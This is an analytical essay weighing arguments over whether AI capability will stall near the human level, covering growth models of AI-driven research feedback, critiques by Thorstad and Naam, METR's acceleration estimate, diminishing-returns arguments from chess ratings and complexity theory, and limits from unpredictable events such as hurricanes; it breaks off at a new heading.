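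An AI that learned fast enough would not need to practise each job beforehand, since it could learn the job once deployed. Reed replies that nobody can tell which learning method is best without testing them on a varied set of real problems. This seems the weakest part of his argument, because developers can already test methods on thousands of video games with unfamiliar rules and automatic scores. AI systems improved rapidly this year on ARC-AGI-3, which tests this kind of learning. Quick learning in games may not carry over fully to running a company, but Reed's argument works only if very little of it does.

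He argues that superintelligence will be delayed, but he says outright that it is possible. He expects it to come through the slow, expensive work of putting AI into real jobs and collecting data there. A shortage of practice wouldn't hold AI at the human level either, because people are short of practice too. A chief executive might negotiate a dozen mergers in a career. An AI that worked on a thousand and pooled what it learned would have far more experience than any person, provided its clients let it keep the data.

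### Building something as able as oneself

Researchers might find it hardest to improve a system that is about as able as they are. They can see an AI's mistakes and know what a better answer would look like while it is clearly worse than they are, but not once it matches them. If beings with a different level of ability were doing the research, progress would slow near their level instead. This would explain a stall near the human level even if that level had no special place on the scale of possible minds.

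The people who wrote the best chess programs could not play nearly as well as their programs did. They didn't need to, because they could tell from the results of games which version was stronger. Researchers have difficulty improving a system beyond their own level only where they have to rely on their own judgment of its output.

How much AI research itself depends on such judgment also matters. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, because researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model for the same computing power, and the field has needed little new theory. An AI researcher Patel knows thinks that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years before its introduction in 2017 by combining ideas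 already in circulation. AI systems found such combinations in mathematics this year, and Patel expects them to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Patel used to hold the opposite view. In May, Reed cited him as someone who thought AI would have to spread through the economy before it could improve explosively. Reed's objection still applies to part of Patel's new argument, because "a better model" usually means one with better scores. An AI researcher that uses benchmarks to refine training methods will improve whatever the benchmarks measure. *Intermediate Superintelligence* expresses less confidence than Patel that intelligence helps much with AI research, which includes a lot of routine work. A superintelligent researcher might be three times as productive as a human one, or a thousand times.

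AIs doing research at the human level might also find their own level the hardest to exceed. But there would be many more of them than the people they replaced, they would work much faster, and their numbers would grow as their methods improved.

### A growth equation

Ord's paper sets out a standard model of this feedback. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

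$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ measures how capable AI is, and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ rises. $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5. The exponent $\beta$, which is greater than 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as $A$ rises.

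Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let $C$ be the computing power available for it, and let $A$ be the amount of labour that each unit of computing power supplies, so that $L = CA$. If $C$ stays fixed, the equation becomes

$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}, \qquad k=\delta C^{\lambda}, \qquad r = 1+\lambda-\beta$$

Whether growth speeds up depends on which of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is larger. Each time $A$ doubles, so does the labour, which multiplies research output by $2^{\lambda}$. The next doubling needs $2^{\beta}$ times as much output, so it takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last one. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $r$ is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. With $\beta = 0.8$, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent more. Starting from $A = 1$, and setting $k$ to 1 per year, the two cases go like this:

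| Years | $A$ when $\beta = 0.4$ | $A$ when $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 19 |
| 5 | infinite | 32 |
| 10 | – | 243 |

After a year, the two cases are still close together. By the fifth year, one has reached infinity, which Ord takes as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the same condition, that doubling research effort with the same number of chips must at least double the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research leave open whether this condition holds, but the article says there is a good chance that it does.

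Neither case leads to a strict plateau, which would require the rate of improvement to fall to zero at some level. Like rising recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, diminishing returns slow growth here without stopping it, because $kA^r$ is positive whenever $A$ and $k$ are. Very steep diminishing returns can still look like a plateau. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 3$, $A$ takes about 104 years to rise tenfold and about 26,000 years to rise a hundredfold.

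The model can't show that no such level exists, because it assumes a formula that never reaches zero. Ord makes this point himself, and shows how easily a different formula can produce a plateau. One example is logistic growth:

$$\dot{A} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

The second term is tiny at first and cancels the first when $A$ reaches $K$. If $K$ is 1,000, growth at $A = 10$ is only 1 per cent slower than with no ceiling. Someone measuring progress at that stage would have little chance of telling whether the ceiling was at a thousand or a million.

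### Ceilings and phases

Ord lists several ceilings that could bring the rate of improvement to zero:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, and could lose a game that was stacked against it.
- A given amount of matter and energy may support only so much intelligence, and the solar system has only one star.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
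- The best possible neural network may fall far short of what other algorithms could do with the same computing power.
- The available training data may lack much of what a system would need to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it before it reaches any of these limits.

Only the shortage of training data is obviously connected to people. The starting AI's flaws might be too, if it got them from its human makers. The other ceilings depend on physics, chips and mathematics, and would be the same if humans had never existed.

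Ord also considers a limit on how fast improvement can go. He calls the time for one pass around the feedback loop the generation time. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips could take decades. A minimum generation time would keep $A$ from becoming infinite, but it would not make $A$ level off. Suppose each generation doubles $A$, and the generation time halves from two years to one, then to six months, then to three. If it could keep halving, $A$ would become infinite after four years. If three months is the minimum, $A$ will have grown sixteenfold after three years and nine months, and will grow sixteenfold again every year after that.

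Ord thinks progress might therefore go through four phases. While people do the research, $A$ grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, $A$ approaches a ceiling and levels off. This account gives no reason to expect the ceiling to be near the human level, and in his diagram it is far above the starting point.

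In most of these models, $A$ measures efficiency, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. If $A$ rises a thousandfold, the same computers can do the work of a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each researcher could in principle stay at the human level. Ord says that this is really a model of an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he adds that even unlimited computing power might not make a system better than people at everything, because some fields have no clean way to score its work.

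Efficiency and intelligence are partly linked, though, since a more efficient system can use the computing power it saves to think longer about one problem.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the fullest philosophical case against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that predicting one is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and points out that even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

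Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014, but only because increased spending on research made up for an eighteenfold fall in its productivity. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find.

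The figures for chips actually favour the other side when combined with Ord's equation. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over the period. A steady pace means that $L^{\lambda}$ rises in step with $A^{\beta}$, which gives

$$\frac{\beta}{\lambda} = \frac{\ln 18}{\ln 3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.19$$

So $\lambda$ was about five times as large as $\beta$. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have risen three-million-fold when an eighteenfold rise was enough. The same may not hold for algorithms, and Thorstad notes that chips are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. But his evidence shows only that research gets harder, which most models of an explosion already assume, and not that it gets harder too quickly for AI labour to keep up.

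Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a calculation becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole calculation runs only ten times faster. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speedup is still large. Ord points out that AI research at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into each year, which he considers dangerous even without an intelligence explosion.

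His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The objection is fair, although whether a gain counts as linear depends partly on the scale. Linear gains are also not evidence of a plateau, since chess programs gained rating points at much the same pace before and after they passed the best humans.

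Thorstad's criticisms of the arguments for an explosion are stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. Ord's mathematics supports the first reply, because returns over a limited range can't show whether growth will explode. That is also a reason not to infer too much from drugs and crop yields.

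Thorstad grants that even if ideas become harder to find, this may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Building an AI somewhat better than the best experts at most things would require going no further than that, so you can accept nearly everything he says and still expect AI to pass the human level.

### Naam and the evidence from AI companies

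The main sceptical case based on recent data comes from the futurist Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if each gain leads to another a fifth as large, an initial gain of 1 adds up to a total of 1.25. If each leads to another a tenth as large, the total is about 1.11. AI would then speed up progress a little, but people and new computers would still have to supply most of it.

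*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in capability should speed up research less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas later reached a similar conclusion, although they accept that progress has accelerated. They find that each unit of progress costs more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

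In October, Naam (2026) doubted in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains in capability. In Ord's terms, Naam expects $\lambda$ to be low. *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts that adding more agents and computing power to a problem will bring more repetition and waste.

The most important reply was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports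 that METR also observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

If this is right, Naam was wrong that progress was not accelerating, but the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on benchmarks. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. A single speed-up of that size is compatible with a loop whose effects fade. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most of the disagreement is about whether it will compound.

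The evidence is also incomplete, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress was measured with Anthropic's own index of capabilities and that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. invertedpassion adds that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and benefits from appearing to speed up. Still, other figures also suggest that progress is accelerating. Patel reports that Anthropic says Claude led more than 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will go on handling only small pieces of research.

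Forecasts still differ widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But none of these sceptics predicts a plateau. Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

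### Whether the human level is special

A weak feedback loop, ideas that take a lot of work to find, and slow generations would all make progress slower at any level of ability. Explaining a stall near the human level in particular requires a mechanism that depends on people or a reason to think that people are already near a limit.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that progress might stall because the number of possibilities in complex problems may grow so quickly that going far beyond a talented human takes very large resources. Its evidence is that computers' lead over people was astronomical in multiplication, large but smaller in chess, and non-existent in software engineering and novel writing. But the same pattern would appear if machines reached the more complex fields later. Mathematical research is also complex and open-ended, and AI went from high-school problems to famous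 conjectures in about two years.

Human data and human grading are better candidates, because they would cause a stall near the human level in fields where there is no other way to tell a good answer from a bad one. AI might then far surpass people in mathematics, programming and AI research, but only match the best experts at diplomacy or choosing whom to promote. That would count as a plateau if most of what people care about is like diplomacy.

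How long a stall lasted would depend on how soon outcomes showed whether the AI's judgments were good in cases where experts couldn't tell. An employer finds out within a few years whether a promotion was a good idea, and an AI that followed a million promotions could learn from the results without asking any expert. A peace treaty may take decades to succeed or fail, and there are few treaties to learn from. In such fields, AI could stay near the level of the best human judgment for a long time, unless skills it had learned elsewhere helped.

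## How to tell whether the returns from intelligence diminish

Even if AI systems keep getting more intelligent, each gain might achieve less than the one before. People often support this low-returns claim with a chart that levels off, but whether a chart levels off can depend on the chosen scale.

### Chess ratings

The Elo ratings that record the history of chess programs are a good example. When one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the odds in favour of the stronger player are $10^{d/400}$ to 1. With a lead of 400 points the odds are 10 to 1, so the stronger player can expect 10 points out of every 11, or about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a point. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and then gains 200 rating points a year:

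| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rate of progress looks different in each. The lead grows by the same amount every year. The odds roughly triple every year, which is exponential growth. The expected score rises by 26 percentage points in the first year and by 2 in the fourth, which makes progress look nearly over.

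The relation between skill and computing power is just as ambiguous. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that a tenfold increase in computing power goes with about 242 more rating points in chess, and describes this as a linear improvement from an exponential increase. But 242 more points also multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about four. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) points out that if ratings rise with the logarithm of computing power, then playing strength rises as a power of it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that in Hex, a board game without draws, a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the time. Doubling the computing power therefore doubles the odds, from even to 2 to 1.

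The computer scientist Ed Felten defended the rating scale in January 2018, in a series of sceptical posts for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. He accepted that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, but still thought ratings the more natural measure, partly because the US Chess Federation sorts players into 200-point classes. Those classes show that ratings are convenient for sorting players, but not that every 200-point gain is worth the same.

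Even on the rating scale, gains that take exponentially more computing power need not slow down. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if each improvement takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, one still arrives every year.

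### What survives a change of scale

Ord sees the same problem in measures of AI progress generally. A single set of data can show increasing returns on one fairly natural scale and diminishing returns on another, and people who publish such data rarely say why they chose their scale.

Every scale that ranks systems by skill puts a more skilled system above a less skilled one, and shows a flat line if a system has stopped improving altogether. A true plateau is therefore less ambiguous than diminishing returns.

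A quantity that grows without limit on one scale may level off on another. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so playing strength and Elo ratings agree on this point. A percentage, however, can't go above 100. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes on some set of tasks. The average time between its failures might go to infinity, while the share of answers it gets right reaches 100 per cent. Both measures then describe a system that never fails at those tasks, which may be quite narrow.

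A maximum score also affects comparisons between developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, where both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The paper proves that the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with an upper limit, but never closes on many measures without one. For example, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion as reliably as a supercomputer can, but it would still lose to the supercomputer.

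Chess ratings probably have a maximum too, although AI Impacts knows of none. Felten imagines a player who plays perfectly in half of her games against an opponent who always plays perfectly. She should get half the points from her perfect games, so she scores at least 25 per cent overall. The perfect player's odds are therefore no better than 3 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 rating points. Felten used estimates of how often the best programs make mistakes to put the rating of perfect play at around 3600. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses 4000, assuming that a strong enough player can always force a draw. Even at 3600, a perfect player would have odds of about 62 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his best.

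### Measuring by the goal

Felten points out that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold without making people ten billion times happier, because people don't value computing power for its own sake. They don't value rating points for their own sake either. Returns should be measured by how much an agent gets of what it wants.

This also settles which scale to use, because the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility show which scale is right. The agent would choose differently between gambles if it replaced its utilities with their logarithms. For example, one chess player might get a prize for winning a single game, and another only for winning ten in a row. If we ignore draws, a 200-point rating lead raises the first player's chance of the prize from 50 to 76 per cent, and another 200 points raise it to 91. The second player's chance rises from 0.1 to 6 per cent,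 and then to 39. The second 200 points therefore add less than the first 200 to one player's chance, but about five times as much to the other's.

Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example with two software engineers who use the same AI. One has to check the AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so the benefit ends at 100 per cent accuracy. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so the benefit has no such limit.

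Returns can still diminish when we measure the right thing. Thompson and colleagues found that the oil company BP's drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, and report that an onshore well costs at least $4.9 million. Suppose 40 per cent of wells find oil. The first tenfold increase would raise this to 83 per cent and save at least $6 million per successful well. The next could add at most 17 points, and might save only $1 million. (The company can't simply stop there, because drilling gets about 14 points harder every year as the easy wells run out.)

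### Better predictions and longer plans

Some sceptics argue that each improvement in prediction adds less real-world capability than the last, and use insurance as an example. Suppose an insurer charges $100,000 for a policy that pays $1 million if some event happens. If the insurer is 90 per cent sure that the event won't happen to a customer, the expected payout is $100,000 and the policy earns nothing. If it can find customers for whom it is 99 per cent sure, the expected payout falls to $10,000 and each policy earns $90,000. At 99.9 per cent, each policy earns another $9,000, and at 99.99 per cent another $900.

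The arithmetic is right, but the example caps the value of a prediction. An insurer that predicts perfectly can't earn more than $100,000 per policy, and one that is 99 per cent sure already earns $90,000.

The same improvements look very different to an agent with a long plan. If any mistake ruins the plan and each step succeeds with probability $p$, a plan of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest plan that succeeds with probability $s$:

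$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

This table compares the insurer with the planner:

| Reliability | Extra profit per policy | Success of a 1,000-step plan | Steps in a plan that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | almost 0 | 7 |
| 99% | $90,000 | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | $9,000 | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | $900 | 90% | 6,931 |
| 99.999% | $90 | 99% | 69,314 |

Going from 90 to 99 per cent is worth more to the insurer than all later improvements together, but it does almost nothing for the 1,000-step plan. The next improvement is worth only $9,000 to the insurer, but it raises the plan's chance of success from almost zero to more than a third. The one after that raises the chance to 90 per cent, an even larger gain. After that, the returns on this plan diminish too, and returns keep rising only for an agent that has longer plans to try.

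The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that real models can do worse than the formula predicts. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. When they had to answer without reasoning in writing first, even the best had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Their accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make others. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

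Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right, then catches and fixes nine tenths of its mistakes, ends up with 99.9 per cent of them right. People finish long projects largely in this way. Breaking a plan into parts also helps, because someone can check each part before the next one starts, so near-perfect reliability on each step matters less.

High returns can also be expensive to get. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving a model's error rate just by scaling up its training would take about 90 times as much computing power. At that rate, each new row of the table would take about three million times as much as the last. This is why a large benefit from reliability doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it, though developers have cheaper methods, such as letting a model reason for longer.

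### The argument from computational complexity

Another argument for low returns comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest route through 20 towns and has a computer that checks every route. A computer a million times faster could handle only 24 towns in the same time, because each extra town multiplies the number of routes by 20 or more. If most important problems are like this, a far more powerful AI would solve only slightly larger ones and achieve only slightly more.

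Felten applied this to AI that designs better AI. Like Thorstad, he pointed out that chess ratings rose steadily while computing power grew exponentially, and he thought it very plausible that returns diminish similarly in machine design. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow only slightly faster than linearly, much as in Ord's equation with $r$ near 0. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess. His comparison also depends on measuring progress by ratings, since the same programs' odds of winning rose exponentially.

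The writer Gwern answers the complexity argument premise by premise in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 places without checking every route. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 places that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible, a difference a delivery company would hardly notice. Approximation has limits too, as the Unique Games proof shows, but those limits concern the worst case, and real delivery routes are usually easier.

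Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as how fast a particular machine runs. Two agents can face the same increase in difficulty while one is a thousand times faster than the other. This reply is weaker for problems like the traveling salesman's when no method is better than checking every route, since even a millionfold speedup lets an agent handle only four more towns. If the work grows only with the square of the problem's size, the same speedup lets an agent solve a problem 1,000 times as large.

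Gwern's best reply is that a small advantage at each step can decide a contest. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above Carlsen's peak, giving it an expected score of about 94 per cent. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Small advantages can also accumulate. An investor who earns 7 per cent a year ends up with 60 per cent more after 50 years than one who earns 6 per cent.

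People face the same complexity limits as machines. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them need never worry about finding work. The article replies that chess and Go are hard in this sense, and machines surpassed people at both. Machines have since done much the same on many open problems in mathematics.

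An episode from October shows how little we can learn about practice from complexity theory. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible assignments. The hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with $n$, whatever the method. It is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had found a method whose running time grows more slowly.

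*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates how large a puzzle has to be before the new method helps. If the puzzle has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, the method still tries every assignment, and no computer could store a larger puzzle. The result takes away one of theorists' main assumptions about which problems are hard, but it doesn't make any puzzle that anyone could write down easier to solve.

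### When returns diminish, hold steady or rise

Returns diminish when a goal has a natural limit and the agent is already close to it. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* models an AI whose error rate falls exponentially, with one fixed value for a right answer and another for a wrong one. In this model, the AI adds nothing until it makes fewer mistakes than people. Its value then rises sharply and soon flattens, so most of the benefit comes shortly after it passes the human level.

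If people are wrong 5 per cent of the time, even a perfect AI can add only $0.05(R-W)$ per decision. On a task where people are wrong 95 per cent of the time, the possible gain is 19 times as large. The model therefore supports the low-returns claim only for tasks that people already do well. Felten concedes that better answers to one problem may help with others, an effect the model leaves out.

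Returns hold steady when a goal consists of many separate jobs and there are always more to do. An AI that reads medical scans twice as fast is worth twice as much, as long as there are unread scans.

Returns rise when many things must all go right, or when a small lead wins the whole prize, but only up to a point. In a single game of chess, an extra rating point adds most to a player's expected score when the two sides are level, and less and less as the player pulls ahead. A program playing people therefore gains most from an extra point at the human level, though that level moves up once its opponents are programs too. In a long plan, cutting the error rate by a given factor helps most when the agent makes about one ruinous mistake per plan. An agent that makes many more will almost certainly fail even after some improvement, and one that makes far fewer has little left to gain.

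Judging the returns from intelligence by people's existing work makes it easy to underestimate what greater intelligence could do. People mostly take on projects they can usually finish, so in that work they have often passed the point where extra reliability helps most. Their existing work also leaves out the plans they would almost certainly fail to finish. Someone who makes one ruinous mistake in every 10,000 steps will finish a 1,000-step plan nine times out of ten, but has almost no chance of finishing a million-step plan. An AI that made one such mistake in every ten million steps would finish the million-step plan nine times out of ten.

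## The limits set by unpredictable events

A storm, a war or a change of government can make a long plan fail even if every step is sound. If nobody could have foreseen the event, a more intelligent planner would have done no better. Some writers think so much depends on events like these that AI has little room to improve on people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by the randomness of the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit it sets, which leaves AI little room to do better. Machines could go far past people at chess because human slowness matters a great deal there, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess. They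 don't claim that AI has an upper bound near the human level, and they expect its capabilities to go on increasing indefinitely.

They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

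### What makes an error irreducible

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given all the available information, an event has probability $p$, and a forecaster says $f$. If $o$ is the outcome, the expected score is

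$$\mathbb{E}[(f-o)^2] = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Better forecasting can reduce the first term to zero, but it cannot reduce the second. If $p$ is 0.7, the second term is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's.

The second term depends on what information is available, though. Suppose a private poll would show that the chance is really 90 per cent in half of these cases and 50 per cent in the other half. For anyone who has seen the poll, the irreducible part falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.17. A forecaster who knows more can therefore avoid some of the error that is irreducible for one who knows less.

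Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a broader version of the argument. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems and playing chess. But he argues that most decisions concern complex systems, such as societies, people, the weather, markets and ecosystems, where extra reasoning soon brings diminishing returns because reliable information is limited. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime and when, since nobody has data on what everyone is feeling and doing.

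### Chaos

Some systems are hard to predict even though nothing in them is random. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error about the future, as Noahpinion points out in discussing the limits of intelligence. If the error starts at $\varepsilon$ and doubles every $\tau$ days, it reaches a size $\Delta$, at which the forecast is useless, after

$$T = \tau \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

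Suppose a forecaster knows an object's position to within a kilometre, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast that is off by 1,000 kilometres is useless. The forecast then lasts about 20 days. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely, to within a metre, adds only about 20 days. Adding 20 more would require measurements accurate to a millimetre.

That is a steep form of diminishing returns, but it isn't a strict limit, because better measurements always extend the forecast a little. The atmosphere may have a strict limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in it could grow faster than large ones. Suppose that halving the starting error extends the forecast by two days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total extension then never reaches four days, however many times the forecaster halves the error.

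Chaos limits what anyone can predict, but forecasters also make errors because they use bad models and neglect evidence. A better forecaster could avoid those errors.

### Information that nobody uses

Greater intelligence cannot supply a measurement that nobody has taken, but it can get more out of the existing ones, and forecasting tournaments suggest that people leave many of them unused. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives examples in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville says that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

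Human forecasters could have read the same Amharic documents, but hardly anyone would learn the language to answer one tournament question. So people may be near the limit of accuracy for the evidence they normally look at, but not for all the evidence they could in principle get.

Some questions depend more on reasoning than on luck. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to say almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. This seems optimistic, since laws and wars could also change the answer, but understanding clearly helps more with this question than with a coin toss.

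### Hurricanes

Weather is one of Heylighen's examples and a standard example of chaos, so it is a good place to look for AI levelling off. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use many computer models and their own judgment to produce an official forecast of each storm's path. In the 2025 Atlantic season, a Google DeepMind model beat the official forecast at nearly every range, with the official forecast coming second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

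The AI model kept its lead in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30 per cent better than the official ones, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good. In October, the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The seasonal averages are much better evidence than this single storm.

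Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement it equates with about a decade of progress in meteorology. If errors doubled every two days, cutting them by 30 per cent would make a forecast useful for about one more day. A one-day gain is large by the standards of the field but small compared with the length of a season.

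The storms were presumably as chaotic as before, and AI weather models start from much the same observations as conventional ones, so the improvement came mostly from making better use of existing data. This counts against Heylighen's view that weather leaves little for a more capable system to find. He could reply that he was writing about reasoning, which is different from learning patterns in decades of weather records, but the distinction matters little in practice if a machine can beat the experts by learning patterns.

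The hurricane results also bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. The official forecasters had the DeepMind model's output when they made their own forecasts, and the model alone still did better, though they could have matched it by copying it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and the same seems true of forecasting hurricane paths.

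### Political events

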